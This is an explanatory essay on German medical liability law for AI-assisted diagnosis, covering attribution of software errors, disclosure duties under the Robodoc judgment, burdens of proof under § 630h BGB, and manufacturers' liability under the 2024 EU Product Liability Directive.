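Stefan Klingbeil and Gerald Spindler object that software has no legal capacity and so cannot have duties to breach. Oliver Brand concludes that the analogy fails because there is no one whose conduct the law could attribute, as do Luisa Mühlböck and Jochen Taupitz in a joint article. These objections, like Katzenmeier's point that software cannot be at fault, are sound under § 278, but they do not remove the advantage a hospital gains by replacing people with machines.

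The analogy to § 831 BGB has broader support, including from Hacker, Spindler and the 73rd Conference of German Jurists in 2022. Katzenmeier mentions a Roman forerunner, the liability of the head of a household for a slave, who, like software, had no legal capacity. § 831 requires the assistant to have acted unlawfully, but not with fault, and Renate Schaub and Brand doubt that software can act unlawfully. Katzenmeier thinks it can, and he wants the legislature to abolish the defence of careful selection and supervision because the analogy would otherwise have little effect.

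Even if it did, the man with the missed lung tumour would not necessarily win. If a court compared the software with a careful human radiologist who could also have missed the faint shadow, the software's error would not be unlawful. The analogy would help him more if a defect had caused the software to miss something a careful human would have seen. But the radiologist who read the same image should normally have seen it too, so the patient could sue for the radiologist's own mistake. Attribution would matter most for results that the physician has no good way to check, such as the six-year cancer risk.

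## What must the patient be told, and who has to prove what?

A physician can treat a patient without any mistake and still be liable, because German law also requires informed consent. The Civil Code (BGB) sets out two separate duties to inform. Under § 630c(2), physicians must explain whatever matters for the treatment itself, such as the diagnosis, the therapy and what the patient has to do next. If the man with the persistent cough needs a CT scan, the physician must tell him so and say how soon he needs it. Failing to do this is a treatment error. Under § 630e, physicians must give patients the information they need to decide whether to consent to a procedure. Before taking a tissue sample from the man's lung, the physician must tell him what the procedure involves, what can go wrong, how urgent it is and what the alternatives are. Without that disclosure, his consent is invalid and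 the procedure is unlawful, however skilfully the physician performs it.

Under § 630c, the patient needs to know about the shadow on the X-ray, but not whether a person or software noticed it first. If a radiologist checks a spot the software has marked and recognises an old scar, there is usually nothing to report. But software can also reveal an old mistake, for example when a hospital runs a new program over its archive and the program marks a tumour that a radiologist plainly overlooked two years ago. If physicians can recognise circumstances that suggest a treatment error, § 630c(2) obliges them to tell the patient on request, and even without a request if this is necessary to avert a danger to health, such as an untreated tumour.

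### When does the physician have to mention the software?

The leading case on disclosure for new technology is the BGH's *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), the Robodoc judgment. In September 1995, surgeons used the Robodoc robot to give a woman an artificial hip. The operation took five and a half hours. The prosthesis fitted exactly, but a nerve was damaged, and she has had trouble with her leg and foot ever since. The courts found no treatment error. The physicians had told her that the method was new and explained the known advantages and disadvantages of operating with and without the robot.

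The BGH held that this was not enough. In standard treatment, a warning that unknown complications are always possible would only confuse the patient. Robodoc, however, first entered clinical testing in the United States in 1992, and the clinic had used it only since 1994. The physicians should have told the patient expressly that the method might carry unknown risks. Only then could the patient choose between the known risks of the old operation and the partly unknown risks of the new one.

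She still lost, because her physicians had warned her about nerve damage, although they were describing the conventional operation. A ward physician had repeated the warning two days before surgery. The BGH reasoned that a patient who accepts a risk and then suffers exactly that harm cannot base a claim on not being told about other risks that never materialised.

The woman also argued that the physicians should have told her that longer operations carry a greater risk of nerve damage. The BGH did not have to decide this, but it said that physicians need not pass on mere conjecture, but must disclose a suspicion once it is firm enough that the patient should be able to consider it. The study that found more nerve damage with the robot did not appear until 2003. A radiology department would likewise not have to repeat every rumour about its software, but if it had a well-founded suspicion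 that the program misses tumours in scarred lungs, it would have to tell at least the patients who have them.

Katzenmeier applies the Robodoc rule to AI. As long as using AI is a new method, physicians must tell patients that it is new and what the risks are, including the possibility of unknown ones. § 630e(1) also requires disclosure of how suitable a measure is for the diagnosis, which depends partly on how the image is read. This supports disclosure even though an AI diagnostic system, unlike Robodoc, only analyses an image that the patient has already agreed to. The case for disclosure is strongest where new software replaces part of the normal reading, and much weaker where it is only an extra check.

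Once the software is no longer new, the physician may still have to mention it as an alternative. In March 2005, the BGH held that the patient must make the choice if several equally indicated and customary methods differ substantially in their risks and chances of success. § 630e(1) now contains this rule. The gain in detected cancers in the Swedish screening trial would probably count as substantial, but the rule applies only if reading with the software and reading without it are both customary. If only a few practices have the software, the rule doesn't require the others to tell patients about it.

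A duty to mention AI in every case would go further than either rule. The Bundesärztekammer treats disclosure of AI use as an ethical requirement, which does not make it a condition of valid consent. The AI Act will require some deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in its Annex III, which include emergency triage but not the ordinary reading of X-rays. Katzenmeier leaves open whether physicians must still disclose the unpredictability of AI once AI has become standard. He would require disclosure as far as the unpredictability matters to the patient's decision. It will rarely matter much when a program only adds a second opinion.

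According to Rheinisches Ärzteblatt's *KI in der Medizin* (2024), Eichelberger considers disclosure to patients by AI a thing of the future, since § 630e requires the treating person, or someone with the necessary training, to inform the patient orally.

### Where the burden of proof lies

In a lawsuit, the patient normally has to prove the treatment error, the damage and the causal link between them. Bayerisches Ärzteblatt (2020) restates this rule in a case where physicians missed lung cancer on an X-ray. Causation is often the hardest to prove, because the cancer might have spread even with an earlier diagnosis.

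The treating side must prove consent and disclosure (§ 630h(2) BGB). If the disclosure was inadequate, a hospital can still argue that the patient would have agreed anyway. The patient must then plausibly show that proper information would have left them genuinely undecided. This is more likely to succeed if untested software was to sort their X-ray than if the software was only an extra check.

The rest of § 630h helps the patient through presumptions, which the treating side can rebut:

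| If this is established | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| A fully controllable risk materialised and injured the patient | A treatment error |
| The record lacks an important, medically required measure or its result, or the hospital did not keep the record | The physician did not take the measure |
| The physician was not qualified for the treatment | The lack of qualification caused the injury |
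| The physician made a gross error that can generally cause such an injury | The error caused the injury |
| The physician failed to gather findings, and further conditions are met | The failure caused the injury |

The presumption about records gives radiologists a reason to write down why they overrode a marking. If a comparison with an older X-ray was important enough to record and the record omits it, the court will presume that it never took place. Whether the marking itself belongs in the record depends on its medical importance. Hospitals must keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends (§ 630f(3) BGB), but the AI Act's minimum for system logs is six months. A marking that exists only in the log may therefore be deleted before the patient learns of the tumour.

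An assumption that something did not happen can also decide causation. DGUV (2015), the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a BGH case in which the parties disputed the cause of a high carbon dioxide value. The lower court should have assumed in the claimants' favour that nobody had given sodium carbonate, which would have ruled out the substance as an alternative cause.

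### Is a wrong AI output a fully controllable risk?

The presumption for fully controllable risks covers dangers from the hospital's equipment or organisation rather than from the patient's body. Katzenmeier argues that it does not normally cover errors by AI, because a hospital can control whether it uses an autonomous system but cannot fully control the system in a particular situation, as the presumption requires. He would apply the presumption only if those providing treatment could have avoided the failure. Oliver Brand takes the opposite view.

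Brand's result has some merit, because the hospital chooses the software, decides which images to feed into it and can switch it off, while the patient can do none of this. If unpredictability were enough to exclude the presumption, a hospital would also benefit from understanding its equipment less.

But the presumption makes sense only for accidents that do not happen in a well-run hospital, because such accidents suggest carelessness. Even a certified diagnostic program that works as intended and receives the right images will miss some tumours, partly because they look different in different bodies. A tumour missed by the software is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the hospital did something wrong.

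This reasoning does not apply to every failure. If the software missed the tumour because the hospital's network sent it another patient's image, or because nobody had installed an update, the hospital could have prevented the mistake and the presumption fits. If a properly working program rated a faint shadow harmless, Katzenmeier's view is more convincing. The patient usually cannot find out which happened. German courts can require a party to explain facts that only it knows. A hospital that wants to rely on the unpredictability of its software should at least have to show that the software was working properly.

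Even if the patient succeeds in this way, the court presumes only the error, and the patient still has to prove that it led to the injury. If the radiologist would have overlooked the shadow even with a working program, the claim fails.

### The shadow on the anaesthetist's X-ray

The rule of causation depends on how the court classifies the physician's mistake. In the best-known example, an anaesthetist ordered a lung X-ray before a knee operation and overlooked a round shadow that was cancer. In December 2010 the BGH held that physicians must notice whatever their specialty requires them to recognise, including chance findings, and not only problems relevant to the anaesthetic. But it classified the oversight as a diagnostic error, because the X-ray existed and the anaesthetist had failed to interpret it correctly. If the court had classified it as a failure to gather findings, the patient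 could have shifted the burden of proof more easily.

A later judgment, the BGH's *Arzthaftung* (2020), reached the opposite result. At a breast screening in April 2012, a woman stated that her right nipple had been slightly drawn in for about a year. The mammogram looked normal, a reading the courts accepted, and the practice wrote to her that it had found nothing unusual. In 2014 physicians diagnosed breast cancer that had reached two lymph nodes. The BGH treated the case as a failure to gather findings. A mammogram is not a reliable way to investigate a drawn-in nipple, so the radiologists had reached their conclusion too early and should have advised further examinations. The woman received €10,000 for pain and suffering and €773.14 for other losses, and the practice must also pay for future damage.

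Critics find the distinction between these cases unfair. Voigt objected that the anaesthetist had never noticed the shadow and so had no finding to misinterpret. The BGH's classification therefore leaves a physician who barely glances at an X-ray better off than one who studies it, sees the shadow and does nothing. Silvia Deuring and Theresa Frauendorfer, who work at Spickhoff's chair in Munich, defended the classification in a 2025 article. They argued that the patient needs help with proof when a physician omits a test, because nobody can know what it would have shown, whereas an expert can still examine an overlooked X-ray years later.

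Deuring and Frauendorfer propose that courts look for the physician's earliest mistake. A physician who settles on a diagnosis before doing the necessary tests has failed to gather findings, while one who does all the necessary tests and then misreads the results has made a diagnostic error, even if the correct diagnosis would have called for more tests. In their example, a dermatologist properly examines a mole with a magnifying instrument and wrongly thinks it harmless. The failure to take a tissue sample is a consequence of that misreading and does not count as a separate mistake.

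Some scholars object that this lets physicians cling to a wrong diagnosis without consequences. Deuring and Frauendorfer answer that the protection ends as soon as new signs suggest the diagnosis could be wrong. Critics on the other side argue that courts already classify too many mistakes as failures to gather findings, which encourages expensive testing. Spickhoff raises a similar concern in his general warning about defensive medicine.

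A case involving an AI warning can fall into either category. If the software marks a shadow and the radiologist scrolls past without noticing the marking, the case resembles the anaesthetist's. This is a diagnostic error because the radiologist overlooked available information. The argument for treating the error leniently is weaker if the software did not save the marking, although an expert can still examine the X-ray.

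If the radiologist notices the marking, cannot explain it and does nothing, the case is closer to that of the drawn-in nipple. The same holds if the marking appears after the radiologist has judged the X-ray normal, because it can be the kind of new sign that ends the protection. The case is harder to classify if the radiologist examines the shadow and wrongly takes it for a scar. This is a diagnostic error if the X-ray was a sufficient basis for that judgment, but if only a CT scan could tell a scar from a tumour, the radiologist made the judgment too early.

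Radiologists may object that the software raises too many false alarms. In the 2020 case, experts made a similar point about the nipple finding, an unspecific sign that predicts cancer only weakly. The courts were not persuaded, because physicians outside the screening programme would have had to investigate it. A high rate of false alarms therefore does not entitle radiologists to ignore markings. But they have to follow up a marking only if their specialty regards that kind of marking as a reason for further tests, and a court could not infer this merely from the fact that the software produced the marking.

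### What 60% and 40% mean

Suppose the radiologist saw the marking on the coughing man's X-ray and failed to order a CT scan that a careful specialist would have ordered. A year later the cancer has spread. To reverse the burden of proof, the man first has to show a sufficient probability that the scan would have produced a result that required action. The courts take "sufficient" to mean more than 50%.

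If the medical expert puts the probability at 60%, the man has met this condition. Failing to act on the result would also have to be a gross error. The BGH's *Arzthaftungsprozess* (2011) describes a finding so clear and serious that misjudging it would be a fundamental error, or failing to react to it a gross one. A large mass in the lung would qualify, but a tiny nodule that physicians would only check again a year later probably would not. The error must also be generally capable of causing the harm, as a year's delay in treating lung cancer is. The court then presumes that the missing scan caused the spread, and the treating side must prove that it did not or show that a causal link was extremely unlikely. If the presumption stands, the man can recover all of his damages rather than 60% of them.

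At 40%, the man cannot use this route. He must convince the court that the scan would have revealed the tumour and that earlier treatment would have prevented the spread, and he will usually fail.

The patient does not have to meet the threshold if omitting the scan was a gross error. In a case about an anaesthetic, the BGH (2011) made clear that ignoring elementary medical rules can be a gross error even if no guideline contains them. A radiologist is unlikely to commit a gross error by dismissing a faint marking, but may well commit one by seeing a marked, obvious mass and sending the patient home.

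If the court classifies the mistake as a diagnostic error, the 60% does not help the patient. The burden of proof then shifts only if the misreading was fundamental, which courts seldom find because diagnosis is often uncertain. A patient whose cancer was overlooked can therefore receive full compensation if the radiologist stopped investigating too soon, but none if the radiologist misread the X-ray.

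### The claim against the manufacturer

If nobody at the hospital was at fault, the patient can still seek damages from the manufacturer. The Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz) does not require fault, but the patient must prove the defect, the damage and causation. As Katzenmeier explains, a flaw in a neural network or its training data is much harder to find than one in an ordinary product, and scholars dispute whether purely digital software is a "product". The manufacturer is not liable under the Act if the defect did not exist, or nobody could have detected it, when the product came onto the market. Tort law adds a duty to monitor products after sale. In tort claims, the courts make the manufacturer disprove fault, and Katzenmeier wants them to make manufacturers of digital products disprove the defect too.

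The new EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 removes some of these obstacles. It expressly covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates under their control. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if they refuse. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect or the causal link is likely.

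Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive. In June 2026, van Hövell was still discussing the German reform from the federal government's draft. If the German act comes late, a patient cannot invoke the directive directly against a private manufacturer, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The new rules apply only to products that come onto the market after the deadline, so courts will continue to apply the old rules to older software for years.

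A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped claimants in fault-based suits, including patients suing physicians. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. § 630h BGB therefore still provides the special rules of proof for claims against physicians and hospitals.
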